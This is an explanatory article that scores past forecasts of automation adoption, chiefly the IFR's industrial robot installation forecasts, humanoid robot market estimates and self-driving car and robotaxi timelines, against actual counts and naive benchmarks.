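# How well bank and consultancy forecasts of automation adoption have held up

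## What did banks and consultancies forecast, and how is such a forecast scored?

Forecasts of automation adoption estimate how quickly businesses and households will take up machines and software that do work people used to do, and how many jobs will be lost as a result. Adoption here means actual use, such as the number of robots installed, the share of firms or workers using a tool, or the share of new cars with a given feature. Since the 1980s, banks, consultancies, market-research firms and trade bodies have published such forecasts for factory robots, self-driving cars, service robots and office software, and now for artificial intelligence. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting to a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces, and its serious uptake by private companies to the 1960s and 1970s.

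### Who makes the forecasts, and who pays

Research departments at investment banks write for people who buy and sell shares. According to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brokerage firms usually give their research away and earn from it indirectly, when an upbeat report brings in trading commissions or helps the firm win investment-banking work from the companies it covers. *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), a Goldman Sachs report on human-shaped robots, includes the standard disclosures that the bank does or seeks business with companies in its reports and pays its analysts partly according to a profit that includes investment-banking revenue. Since 2002, US rules have barred firms from tying an analyst's pay to a particular deal.

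Consultancies such as McKinsey and Roland Berger sell advice to companies and governments. Many of their automation studies are free and advertise the firm to possible clients.

Market-research firms sell the research itself. Gartner, the largest name in information technology research, normally requires a subscription of at least 12 months, and nearly three-quarters of its research contracts were multi-year at the end of 2024. Its readers are mostly executives deciding what to buy. Gartner told its shareholders that it also took in $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting in 2025. Daily Research News Online's *Gartner Momentum Slows* (2026) puts its total revenue that year at $6.5 billion.

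The robotics industry's main trade body is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which offers members a share in a ["unified global voice"](S18).

The International Federation of Robotics collects sales figures from robot makers, publishes the yearly count, and issues forecasts for the current year and the next three. Its robot forecasts are the best known, and it also keeps the count used to score them. The price sheet for its *World Robotics 2026* (2026) lists the industrial robot report at €1,550 and the service robot report at €850, and names industry, investors and research as the intended readers.

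Some much-quoted numbers come from outside the four groups. The Oxford academics Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known estimate of jobs at risk, and the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, has issued several totals for jobs lost and gained.

### Five kinds of statement

People call all of these numbers forecasts, but they differ in what would prove them wrong. Forecasts of units sold are the easiest to check. In September 2026 the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecast 655,000 industrial robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, up from just over 600,000 in 2025. The federation will publish a figure for each forecast year that can be compared with the forecast.

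A market-value forecast multiplies units by price, so an error in either can make it wrong. *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), from the London market-research firm Interact Analysis, forecasts $15 billion in revenue and shipments of over 700,000 units, or roughly $21,000 a robot. If shipments matched the forecast but prices fell to half that, the adoption forecast would be correct and the revenue forecast would be twice the actual figure.

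Other forecasts give a share by a certain year, such as the share of new cars that will drive themselves in 2030. In 2022, when Goldman Sachs analysts first estimated the size of the humanoid robot market, the bank's *Humanoid Robots* described a market that could fill 4% of the projected US manufacturing labour shortage by 2030. Because the shortage is itself a projection, anyone scoring the 4% would first need to establish how large the shortage turned out to be.

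A date of availability is the year when something is forecast to become possible or worth buying. Du and Isayama expected humanoid robots to become economically viable in factories between 2024 and 2027 and in homes between 2028 and 2031. This forecast is hard to score because readers might disagree about whether a handful of subsidised robots in one car plant counts as "viable".

The last category is jobs, where two different claims are described in similar terms. Displacement is the number of jobs that automation removes, before counting jobs created elsewhere. "Two million jobs gone by 2030" is a displacement forecast, and it can be checked once 2030 arrives. Exposure is the share of jobs or tasks that technology could in principle do. An exposure estimate includes no date or prediction that anyone will buy the machines, so no outcome can contradict it.

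A calculation by Du and Isayama illustrates the distinction. They estimated how many robots it would take to replace 5%, 10% or 15% of workers in car manufacturing and four dangerous occupations, including coal mining and disaster rescue. The results range from 1.1 million to 3.5 million. If one robot replaces one worker, this implies that about 23 million people work in those jobs, which is an exposure figure. The percentages are assumptions, and Du and Isayama call the exercise a sensitivity test. Quoting it as "3.5 million robots will replace workers" would misrepresent it as a forecast.

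### Ranges and scenarios

A forecast can be a range, which is wrong if the actual figure falls outside it. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5 to 10% a year on average through 2029. Starting from 354,000 in 2025, that growth would give about 430,000 to 518,000 installations in 2029.

The National Research Council describes scenarios as "stories about alternative futures", and they usually come without probabilities. Goldman's 2022 work described a market of $6 billion or more as achievable in 10 to 15 years, and a "blue-sky" market of $154 billion by 2035 if every hurdle of design, cost, technology and public acceptance were "completely overcome". The higher figure is about 26 times the lower. Almost any outcome would fall between them, so the range is not a useful test, and it is fairer to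 score the $6 billion base case. The condition is also easy to leave out when repeating the higher figure, as Electrek (2022), a news site about electric vehicles, did when it reported that the firm estimated the market "could be worth" $154 billion.

### What counts as a robot, or as a self-driving car

The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* uses the fairly tight definition of an industrial robot in ISO 8373, an international standard. An industrial robot is an arm or similar machine that works under automatic control in industry, that its users can reprogram for different jobs, and that has at least three programmable axes of movement. Installations are the robots newly put to work in a year, and operational stock is all the robots in use at the year's end. The operational stock passed five million in 2025.

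In Electronics360's *What Makes a Robot a Robot?* (2013), the market-research analyst Kiran Patel described a broader definition, saying that common Chinese usage could include "just a servo motor with an actuator". A market total under that definition would be larger even though the amount of automation was the same.

The standard defines a service robot much more loosely, as a robot that performs useful tasks for people or equipment. The IFR divides service robots into consumer machines, which anyone can operate, and professional ones, which need a trained operator. It leaves out military robots, most drones and self-driving passenger vehicles. A wheeled platform that finds its own way around a warehouse is a service robot. If the platform has an arm, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so one machine appears in two sets of statistics.

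*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, is the usual reference for levels of automation in cars. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set limits, such as a district, a speed or a kind of weather, and it brings itself to a safe state if something fails. At Level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers with no driver.

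SAE International applies these levels to the feature in use, not to the car as a whole, so one car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on a motorway. The limits on where a feature can operate matter as much as its level. Level 4 shuttles on enclosed tracks have carried airport passengers for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 vehicles by 2020" that didn't state such limits would already have been true when it was made. SAE International avoids the term "self-driving" because some people use it for a car with no driver present and others for a system that does any part of the driving.

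### The measures, with an invented example

Suppose a market stands at 100 units a year. An analyst forecasts that it will double in three years, but three years later it has reached 150. The forecast's horizon is the time between its publication and the date it is for, in this case three years.

Forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. If a market is forecast to double from 100 to 200 in three years but reaches only 150, the error is (200 − 150) / 150, or +33%, where the plus sign means the forecast was too high. The forecast implied growth of 26% a year, but the market grew 14.5% a year. At that rate it would pass 200 a little over five years from the start, so the time slip, the delay in reaching the forecast level, is about two years.

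A naive benchmark is a forecast anyone could make without expertise, such as continuing the recent growth rate. If the invented market had been growing by 10% a year before the analyst wrote, continuing that rate gives a forecast of 133.

| | Analyst | Naive benchmark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 26% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Units in year three | 200 | 133 | 150 |
| Forecast error | +33% | -11% | |

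The benchmark is wrong too, on the low side, but by a third as much. The analyst's expertise made the number worse.

Even +33% understates the analyst's error, because the analyst predicted 100 extra units a year and only 50 came. The understatement is far greater for stocks. A forecast of one year's robot installations that is 20% too high misses by about 120,000 robots, but that changes an operational stock of five million by little more than 2%. A small error on the stock is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast.

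The scorer also has to fix the benchmark rule before looking at the outcome, because different spans of past years give different benchmarks. Installations of industrial robots grew by 11% in 2025, for example, and four more years at that rate would bring them to about 910,000 in 2029. Against that benchmark, the IFR's forecast of 806,000 is cautious.

Forecasts of dates can be scored only by their time slip, and if the event has not happened yet, the slip is given as a minimum, such as "at least six years so far". A few studies use looser tests. For example, they may count a forecast as right if its error is within 30% of its horizon.

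A National Research Council committee argued that a forecast succeeds when it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. By that standard, scoring accuracy alone is not enough, since a warning may be useful because it prompts people to prevent what it predicted. But outsiders can check a forecast's accuracy, while nobody can observe the decisions people would have made without it.

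### Where scoring goes wrong

Definitions can change between a forecast and its outcome. The IFR counted medical robots as professional service robots until the 2024 edition of its report, which gave them a separate category. An older forecast for professional service robots will therefore look too high against a newer count unless medical robots are added back to the count.

Recorded outcomes can also change. In its 2025 survey, the IFR asked makers of service robots for their 2023 sales as well as their 2024 sales, so it could correct the 2023 figure it had already published. If a later count raises the market in the invented example by a tenth throughout, from 100 to 110 at the start and from 150 to 165 at the end, the analyst's error falls from +33% to +21% even though the forecast is the same. The growth rate is still 14.5% a year, which is a good reason to compare growth rates as well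 as levels.

People remember forecasts selectively. The National Research Council retells three well-known failures: IBM with the personal computer, AT&T with the mobile phone and the internet, and Xerox with the graphical screen. All three companies underrated a technology, and someone who knew only those stories would conclude that forecasts tend to be too low. Someone who knew only old promises about household robots would conclude the opposite. Both groups of examples leave out most of the dull successes. Scoring every vintage, or yearly edition, of a regularly reissued forecast avoids relying on the ones people happen to remember.

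Many of the largest forecasts are not due for years, but how often forecasters revise them already gives some evidence of their reliability. In February 2024, Goldman Sachs (2024) announced that it had raised its projection for humanoid robots in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion, about a year after its first estimate. If $38 billion proves correct, the earlier figure was 84% too low; if $6 billion does, the later one was 533% too high. The percentages differ so much because the error is divided by the outcome, so it can never fall below -100% but has no upper limit. Good forecasters revise their estimates when they get new evidence, but such a large revision in about a year means that the original estimate was far more uncertain than a single figure conveyed.

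The other evidence is the growth still needed. In May 2026, Interact Analysis put annual humanoid shipments below 100,000. Shipments must grow by at least 24% a year for nine years to pass 700,000 in 2035, and by at least 34% a year to reach the 1.4 million that Du and Isayama forecast. For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics calls India's 27% annual growth in industrial robots from 2020 to 2025 remarkable, and India still installs only about 10,500 a year.

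## How accurate were forecasts of factory robot sales?

From 2013 to 2025, the IFR's forecasts of industrial robot installations were off by an average of about 8% for the current year and about 18% for three years ahead. They were too low when the market boomed and too high when it stalled.

### How the IFR makes its forecasts

The IFR's *Introduction* (2020), the methods chapter of that year's report, lists what goes into a forecast: economic conditions, technical progress, and the opinions of leading robot makers, large robot users and national robot associations. *Robots Grow in Numbers*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, attributes the figures to projections by the IFR's member robot makers. Those companies can see their own order books, which outsiders cannot, but they also gain if customers and investors expect automation to grow.

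The IFR's yearly report comes out in September or October. Its latest full-year count is for the previous year, so a forecast for three years ahead covers four years of growth.

### The forecasts beside the counts

The counts below are the IFR's first published figures for each year. The 2014 figure is a preliminary one from Computer & Automation's *Industrial robotics*. The 2017 forecast starts from the IFR's forecast of 200,000 for 2014 and applies the 12% annual growth that ASME reported. Both figures for 2025 are round because the IFR forecast installations "approaching 700,000" and later announced "more than 600,000". A dash marks a year with no forecast to score.

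| Year | Robots installed | Forecast that autumn | Error | Forecast three years earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 178,000 | 162,000 | -9% | – | – |
| 2014 | 225,000 | 200,000 | -11% | – | – |
| 2015 | 254,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 294,000 | 290,000 | -1% | 192,000 | -35% |
| 2017 | 381,000 | 346,000 | -9% | 281,000 | -26% |
| 2018 | 422,000 | – | – | 400,000 | -5% |
| 2019 | 373,000 | 421,000 | +13% | 414,000 | +11% |
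| 2020 | 384,000 | – | – | 521,000 | +36% |
| 2021 | 517,000 | 435,000 | -16% | 630,000 | +22% |
| 2022 | 553,000 | 570,000 | +3% | 584,000 | +6% |
| 2023 | 541,000 | 590,000 | +9% | – | – |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 541,000 | 0% | 500,000 | -8% |
| 2025 | 600,000 | 575,000 | -4% | 700,000 | +17% |

The IFR's ten same-year forecasts were 3% too low on average. Forecasting that each year would match the one before would have missed by 12 or 13%. The IFR's typical miss was about five percentage points smaller, which is a modest gain given that it forecasts after nine months of the year have passed and can consult robot makers.

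The largest same-year miss came in 2021. On 28 October, IFR (2021) forecast 435,000 installations for that year and 500,000 for 2024. *World Robotics 2022* (Müller, 2022) put the final count for 2021 at 517,385, already above the forecast for 2024.

One reason for such misses is that sales data arrive slowly. Early in 2014, the IFR still estimated 2013 sales at 168,000 robots. By June it had a count of 179,000, according to Vision Systems Design's *Robotics industry report shows record growth for in 2013* (2014), so its estimate had been 6% too low.

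The total forecast for 2024 was almost exactly right because errors in different regions cancelled out. *World Robotics 2024* (Müller, 2024) forecast 276,000 installations in China and more than 50,000 in North America. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) reported 295,045 in China and a total of 43,545 in the United States, Mexico and Canada. The forecast was 6% too low for China and at least 15% too high for North America.

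The IFR has also published true one-year-ahead forecasts, made in autumn for the following calendar year, a horizon between the two in the table. The four that can be scored were 15% too low for 2017, 10% too low for 2018, and 11% too high for both 2023 and 2024. The average miss was 12%, so the errors grow steadily with the horizon.

Whether a forecast looks too low or too high can also depend on the target year. In September 2016, IFR (2016) forecast 290,000 robot installations for that year (1% too low), 322,000 for 2017 (15% too low), 363,000 for 2018 (14% too low) and 414,000 for 2019 (11% too high).

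### The errors follow the business cycle

The IFR's same-year forecasts tended to be too low when the market grew quickly and too high when it shrank or grew slowly. Installations grew by more than 10% in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and the forecast was too low in all six years. It was too high in 2019 and 2023, when installations fell, and in 2022, when they grew only 5%. In 2024 the IFR correctly forecast a flat market.

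The IFR's same-year forecasts implied growth of between 0 and 18%, while actual growth ranged from -12% to +31%. A sensible forecast of a volatile series varies less than the series does, so it will be too low in booms and too high in slumps. This pattern does not by itself show that the IFR is bad at forecasting, but it does show that the IFR could not predict upturns and downturns, even late in the year in which they happened.

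The three-year forecasts had a more serious problem, because they adjusted to the market several years late. The IFR's *Executive Summary* (2013) forecast 191,800 installations for 2016, implying growth of about 5% a year. The federation called this a "rather optimistic forecast" and warned of financial problems in the major markets and of Chinese measures to slow growth. The market grew by about 16% a year over those four years.

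The IFR then raised its expectations. In 2015 it forecast 15% annual growth, to about 400,000 robots in 2018 (Robohub, *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018*, 2015). *How robots conquer industry worldwide* (Gemma and Wyatt, 2017), a presentation by the federation's president and a board member, forecast 521,000 installations for 2020, which also implied growth of about 15% a year. But the boom was nearly over, and the market grew by 7% a year from 2016 to 2020.

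In 2018 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecast 630,000 robot installations for 2021. Bauer, chairman of the federation's committee of robot suppliers, wrote in the foreword to that year's report that he expected more than two million new robots from 2018 to 2021. The actual total for those four years was about 1.7 million.

The trade conflict between the United States and China was the first shock to these forecasts. Robot sales to the electronics industry fell by 14% in 2018. In September 2019, the IFR's *Robot Investment Reaches Record 16.5 billion USD* (2019) quoted IFR president Junji Tsuda as saying that customers tended to postpone investments. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) accordingly forecast that sales would stay flat in 2019, at 420,870 robots. Sales fell by 12% instead, to 373,000. The IFR had identified the cause of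 the slowdown but underestimated its size with only three months of the year left.

The pandemic hurt robot sales less than the IFR feared. The IFR's *Record 2.7 million robots work in factories around the globe* (2020) gave no unit forecast, and IFR president Milton Guerry said a return to the pre-crisis level might take until 2022 or 2023. The IFR's *China leads post pandemic recovery* (2021) put the fall in 2020 at 2%, which was milder than expected. By October 2021 the IFR had revised that to a 0.5% rise, and sales in 2021 were far above any earlier record.

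The pandemic therefore doesn't explain the whole 36% error in the forecast for 2020. Gemma and Wyatt's forecast of 433,000 sales for 2019 was 60,000 too high, before the virus spread. That gap was more than two-fifths the size of the 137,000 gap in 2020.

China then caused the IFR to forecast too few robots. Chinese installations rose by 51% in 2021, and Asia installed 381,000 robots, when the IFR had expected a little over 300,000. Müller attributes much of the surge to soaring demand for consumer electronics during the pandemic and a shortage of electronic components.

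The next reports forecast further growth from this higher level. In 2022 Müller expected almost 570,000 installations that year, 600,000 in 2023 and nearly 700,000 in 2025. Müller (2023), in *World Robotics 2023*, forecast 7% growth for 2023, reasoning that robot demand would not follow the slowdown in the world economy. Demand did follow it, and installations fell by 2%. Electronics firms, which had built up stocks during the shortages, cut their robot purchases by 20%.

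### Which countries caused the misses

China, which now buys more than half of all industrial robots, explains the error in the 2025 forecast. Müller thought annual growth of around 10% was achievable there, which would have meant about 325,000 robots, but China installed 354,000. That difference of nearly 30,000 is larger than the amount by which the IFR underestimated the worldwide total, so the rest of the world must have bought slightly fewer robots than the IFR expected.

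Most of the error in the 2017 forecast for 2020 came from outside China. Gemma and Wyatt forecast 210,000 robot installations in China, 25% more than the 168,400 counted, and their error for Japan was similar. They also forecast 55,000 for the United States and 50,000 for South Korea, but each installed about 31,000, so the forecasts were nearly 80% and 64% too high. Together, the two countries account for about 44,000 of the total overestimate of 137,000 robots, slightly more than China, although China's market was almost three times as large as theirs combined.

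Robot installations had been growing quickly in both countries when the IFR made the forecast. American installations had more than doubled since 2010, and recorded Korean installations had risen 55% in 2015. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016) estimates that true Korean growth that year was 30 to 35%, because several companies only began to report their sales in 2015. Korean installations peaked in 2016 and have stayed near 31,000 a year since 2019.

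Changes in coverage also make the oldest forecast in the table look worse than it was. The IFR's 2012 count for China included imported robots but not those from Chinese makers or those that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn built for itself. The China Robot Industry Alliance began supplying figures for Chinese makers in 2013. In 2016 these companies sold about 27,000 robots in China, 31% of a market of 87,000. Taking those out of the 2016 count reduces the error from -35% to about -28%. Most of the error remains because Chinese demand for foreign robots also grew much faster than the IFR expected.

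The federation also revises its counts in later years. It first counted 381,000 installations in 2017, then raised that to almost 400,000 a year later, mainly because the Chinese total rose from 138,000 to 156,000. Measured against the revised count, the forecast made in 2017 for that year was 13% too low instead of 9%. Most revisions are smaller. The count for 2021, for example, rose by less than 2%, from 517,385 to 526,144.

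Forecasts of China's share of robot installations have been more accurate than forecasts of the total. In 2016 the IFR expected China to take almost 40% of all installations by 2019, and it took 38%. In the same report, the IFR predicted a breakthrough in human-robot collaboration between 2016 and 2019. Collaborative robots, or "cobots", which are designed to work next to people without a cage, made up 4.8% of installations in 2019, and the IFR described the cobot market as "still in its infancy".

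### The forecasts against a naive benchmark

A naive benchmark for the three-year forecasts extends the average annual growth rate of the previous five years for four more years, to the target year. The IFR routinely describes its markets with five-year averages, so the five-year span is not arbitrary. A second benchmark raises annual sales by the same number of robots each year, equal to the average yearly increase over the previous five years.

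| Target year | IFR error | Same growth rate | Same yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | -35% | -29% | -33% |
| 2017 | -26% | -33% | -40% |
| 2018 | -5% | +53% | -15% |
| 2019 | +11% | +23% | -3% |
| 2020 | +36% | +21% | +3% |
| 2021 | +22% | +48% | +8% |
| 2022 | +6% | +52% | +12% |
| 2024 | -8% | -1% | -10% |
| 2025 | +17% | +36% | +16% |
| Average size of error | 18% | 33% | 16% |

The IFR's forecasts were much more accurate than a benchmark that assumes the previous growth rate will continue. The benchmark for 2018 is unfair because it starts from 2009, when the financial crisis cut sales to 60,000 robots, but even without 2018 the benchmark's average error is 30%. Installations grew by 19% a year from 2013 to 2018, and four more years at that rate would have brought them to about 840,000 in 2022. The IFR expected growth to slow and forecast 584,000. The actual number was 553,000.

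The straight line, however, was about as accurate as the IFR. The difference of two percentage points means little with only nine forecasts, and it comes mostly from 2020, when the IFR's error was 33 points larger. In 2016 and 2017, when the market was accelerating, the straight line was no more accurate than the IFR.

The straight-line forecast worked well because annual sales have grown by a fairly steady number of robots over the long run, about 35,000 a year between 2013 and 2025. In percentage terms, the same growth looks like a boom followed by a slowdown. The industry's own experts had order books, contact with customers and detailed knowledge of each country, but their three-year forecasts were no more accurate than the straight line.

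Forecasting total sales over several years is easier than forecasting sales in the last of those years. In 2016 the IFR expected more than 1.4 million new robots from 2016 to 2019, and the annual counts add up to about 1.47 million. Fast growth in 2017 and 2018 made up for the fall in 2019. The forecast would have been useful to a company planning factory space for robot production, whatever its error for 2019.

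### A small error can be a long delay

The same forecasts rank differently when their errors are measured in years instead of percentages. The forecast of 521,000 robots for 2020 had the largest percentage error of the nine, at +36%, but sales reached that level in 2021 on the revised count, only one year late. The 2019 forecast of 584,000 for 2022 was only 6% too high, but sales then stayed flat and did not reach 584,000 until 2025, three years late.

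The two measures disagree because one is the error in the level of sales and the other is the delay in reaching that level. A supplier of robot parts that had built capacity for the 2022 forecast would have had 6% too much, a small problem, but an investor who had paid a price that assumed the growth would arrive in 2022 would have waited twice as long as planned.

The mark of 600,000 robots a year has the longest history of delay. In its 2018 report, the IFR expected the market to be above that mark in 2021. In 2022 it forecast that installations would reach 600,000 in 2023, and in 2023 it moved the date to 2024. They reached it in 2025, so the forecasts were four, two and one years early. Forecasts of 700,000 have also slipped. The IFR expected installations to be close to that mark in 2025, then forecast 718,000 for 2026 in its *Foreword* (2023), and in 2025 Müller expected the market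 to pass 700,000 by 2028. The IFR's latest forecast for 2026 is 655,000. If that is right, the 718,000 forecast was 10% too high.

Robot sales did not generally lag forecasts before 2016. In its 2013 report, the IFR forecast sales of 191,800 robots in 2016, but sales passed that level in 2014.

### Forecasts of the robot stock

Many public claims about automation rely on the number of robots in use (the operational stock), which the IFR has forecast far more accurately than sales. Its 2013 forecast of the stock in 2016 was 9% too low, while its sales forecast for that year was 35% too low. Gemma and Wyatt forecast a stock of 3.05 million for 2020, close to the 3 million the IFR reported, but their sales forecast for that year was 36% too high. In 2019, the IFR's *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan drives global industrial robot sales* forecast almost 4 million robots in use by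 2022, and the actual figure was 3.9 million.

Forecasts of the robot stock were accurate mostly because of how the IFR calculates it. For every country except Japan, where the national association supplies a figure, the IFR doesn't count the robots in use. It assumes that every robot works for 12 years and then leaves service, so the stock is the sum of the last 12 years' installations. When the IFR forecasts the stock three years ahead, most of the robots that will be in it have already been installed.

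The 12-year service life is uncertain. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years was more accurate, while German and American tax rules depreciate robots over five or six years. With a 15-year life, the stock at the end of 2012 would have been 1.5 million instead of 1.24 million, a 21% difference that is larger than any of the stock forecast errors above. With a five-year life, the 2025 stock would be fewer than three million robots instead of five million. The IFR thinks tax schedules understate how long robots last, since owners can refurbish them, but it says the differences need further investigation.

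### Was Oxford Economics "on target"?

*How Robots Change the World*, published in 2019 by the British forecasting and consulting firm Oxford Economics, forecast that robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. James Lambert, who directs the firm's consulting business in Asia, reviewed the study on the firm's blog in *AI and robots in 2025* (Lambert, 2024). He judged its prediction of rapid robot adoption in manufacturing to be "on target" and described robots at the time as "ahead of schedule".

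The stock of factory robots seems to support Lambert. It was 2.4 million at the end of 2018, the last full year before the study, and passed five million in 2025. It grew by about 11% a year, close to the 13% a year of the five years before the study. Lambert cites a surge since the pandemic in robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR figures also show this surge, especially in Asia, where density grew by 12% a year from 2019 to 2024.

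But the stock would have grown strongly even if factories had kept installing 422,000 robots a year, as they did in 2018. Under the 12-year rule, that would give a stock of about 4.5 million at the end of 2025, and the actual figure is only about 10% higher. Most of the doubling since 2018 therefore followed from the level of sales when Oxford Economics made its forecast, so the doubling is weak evidence that the firm foresaw anything.

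Yearly installations are a stricter test of the forecasts, which look less accurate by this measure. Installations grew by about 4% a year between 2018 and 2024, the year of Lambert's review, and were almost flat from 2021. In 2019 the IFR forecast 584,000 installations for 2022, a figure that can stand in for what the industry expected at the time. Yearly installations had still not reached that level when Lambert wrote that robots were ahead of schedule.

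"Rapid adoption" is also too vague to be proved wrong. Growth of either 4% or 15% a year could count as rapid, and Lambert does not compare a forecast number of robots with the actual number. His examples of faster progress are mostly about artificial intelligence and service robots, which he acknowledges the firm underestimated, but the 2019 study did not try to measure these.

Only the forecast's figure of 20 million lost jobs can still prove wrong, and Lambert gives no estimate of how many have been lost so far. If installations follow the IFR's current forecasts to 2029 and grow at the same pace in 2030, the stock of robots would be about 7.3 million at the end of 2030, roughly 4.9 million more than at the end of 2018. If the 20 million jobs are counted from 2019, each additional robot would have to displace about four workers.

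## How far off were forecasts of self-driving cars?

Forecasts of self-driving cars were much less accurate than forecasts of factory robots. The IFR's three-year robot forecasts were typically off by 18%. Most forecasts that named a year for self-driving cars were wrong, because that year passed with none on sale, and the common forecasts of their share of traffic in 2030 are thousands of times higher than today's level. Forecasts of robotaxis were closer. The first driverless service opened in 2020, about when some forecasters expected, though such services took several more years to spread beyond a handful of cities.

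### Sixty-seven timelines

The fullest check on these forecasts is a systematic review by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. They searched four databases for articles and reports that gave a date or a market share for automated passenger cars, either in the United States or worldwide. The search found 2,421 items. They read 633 in full and found only 100 that contained a forecast, most of them repeated from other sources. Tracing these to their originals left 67 forecasts from 43 sources. Readers at the time could easily have mistaken this repetition for agreement between independent forecasts.

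Six of the 67 forecasts appeared between 1967 and 1997 and are about automated highways, where equipment in the road would help cars drive themselves close together. The forecasters expected the technology within about ten years and commercial use in 24 to 35 years. The other 61 forecasts are about cars that drive themselves on ordinary roads, and nearly all date from after 2010. Of these, eight are about when the technology will work, 27 about when people will be able to buy or use it, and 26 about its market share.

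The 27 forecasts of availability, mostly from research organisations and government agencies, had a median horizon of six years. This slightly exaggerates their optimism, because Agrawal and colleagues used the earliest year wherever a source gave a range. For the seven sources that also gave a latest year, the median horizon to that year was ten years. By level of automation, the median horizon was five years for Level 4 and 13 for Level 5.

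Agrawal and colleagues also collected 36 company forecasts from press releases and news reports published between 2010 and September 2022. They did not try to find every forecast and warn that their selection may be biased. They marked each forecast whose date had passed without the promised result.

| What companies forecast | Forecasts | Median years ahead | Marked as missed by September 2022 |
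|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 20 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Ride-hailing, taxis and delivery | 10 | 3.5 | 5 |
| The technology itself | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |

In total, 23 of the 36 forecasts missed, and nearly all of the remaining 13 were for later years. Tesla made six of the forecasts that missed. In 2016 it forecast a driverless trip across the United States by 2017, in 2017 it said full autonomy was two years away, and in 2021 it expected to have the technology by the end of that year. Without Tesla, 17 of 30 forecasts missed, so Tesla's unusual optimism doesn't explain the result.

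Financial interest doesn't fully explain the errors either. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies may have biased their forecasts because they had money at stake, and the median horizon across all forecasts was shorter for companies (four years) than for published research (six years). But researchers and government agencies had much less to gain, and the dates they forecast for mass deployment also passed without it happening.

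### A forecast that came true in Phoenix

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that no forecast of mass deployment had come true, though this depends on what counts as "mass". In 2015 Mark Fields, then chief executive of Ford, forecast that self-driving cars would be available in predefined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. The reviewers listed this under private cars and marked it as missed. Yet in October 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona. If a taxi ride counts as "available", Fields's forecast came true before the end of 2020.

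A forecast from Continental, a German car-parts maker, also looks better on a generous reading. In 2016 the company expected automated cars on controlled-access highways by 2025. By 2023 Mercedes-Benz offered a system in Germany that let drivers stop paying attention on such roads, according to S&P Global Mobility, a car-industry forecaster formerly part of IHS Markit. The system worked only below 60 km/h, but Continental had not specified a speed. Mercedes had expected to have this kind of system, known as Level 3, by 2020, so it was at most three years late.

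The forecasts of wide use were much less accurate. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, forecast in 2017 that it would launch "at scale" in cities by 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with the Boston Consulting Group, counts only one city with a significant robotaxi fleet in 2020, three in 2021 and six in 2024. Even if Cruise gets credit for other companies' fleets, its forecast was about five years early.

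Private self-driving cars for city streets are even later. Nissan forecast in 2016 that self-driving cars would handle city driving by 2020. The industry experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* now expect pilots of private Level 4 cars in cities to begin in 2032. If they are right, Nissan's four-year forecast will have been at least 12 years too early.

Chris Urmson, a self-driving engineer who worked at Google and later ran the start-up Aurora, made a much less ambitious five-year forecast in 2019 than in 2014. In 2014 he expected self-driving cars to be so common by 2019 that his son would never need a driving licence. In 2019 he said there could be thousands of them on the road by 2024.

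### Robotaxis in 2026

The current scale of robotaxi service is a baseline for scoring forecasts for 2030 and after. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and by February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). By the end of October it was operating in 15 US cities.

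Waymo discloses little about the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites estimates by the news agency Bloomberg for each metropolitan area in September 2026. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to these estimates, but only dozens in newer markets such as Denver and San Antonio. The estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, about seven in ten of them in the three largest markets. A month later, Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gave a total of roughly 4,000.

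California publishes the most detailed data, because its Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to report their trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was 50% more than a year earlier, far slower growth than in 2025, when rides tripled. Dividing the rides by Bloomberg's fleet estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles gives at most about 24 rides per car per day. Almost 48% of the miles Waymo drove in the state between July and September had no passenger. A forecast of robotaxi miles and a forecast of passenger miles can therefore differ by a factor of nearly two.

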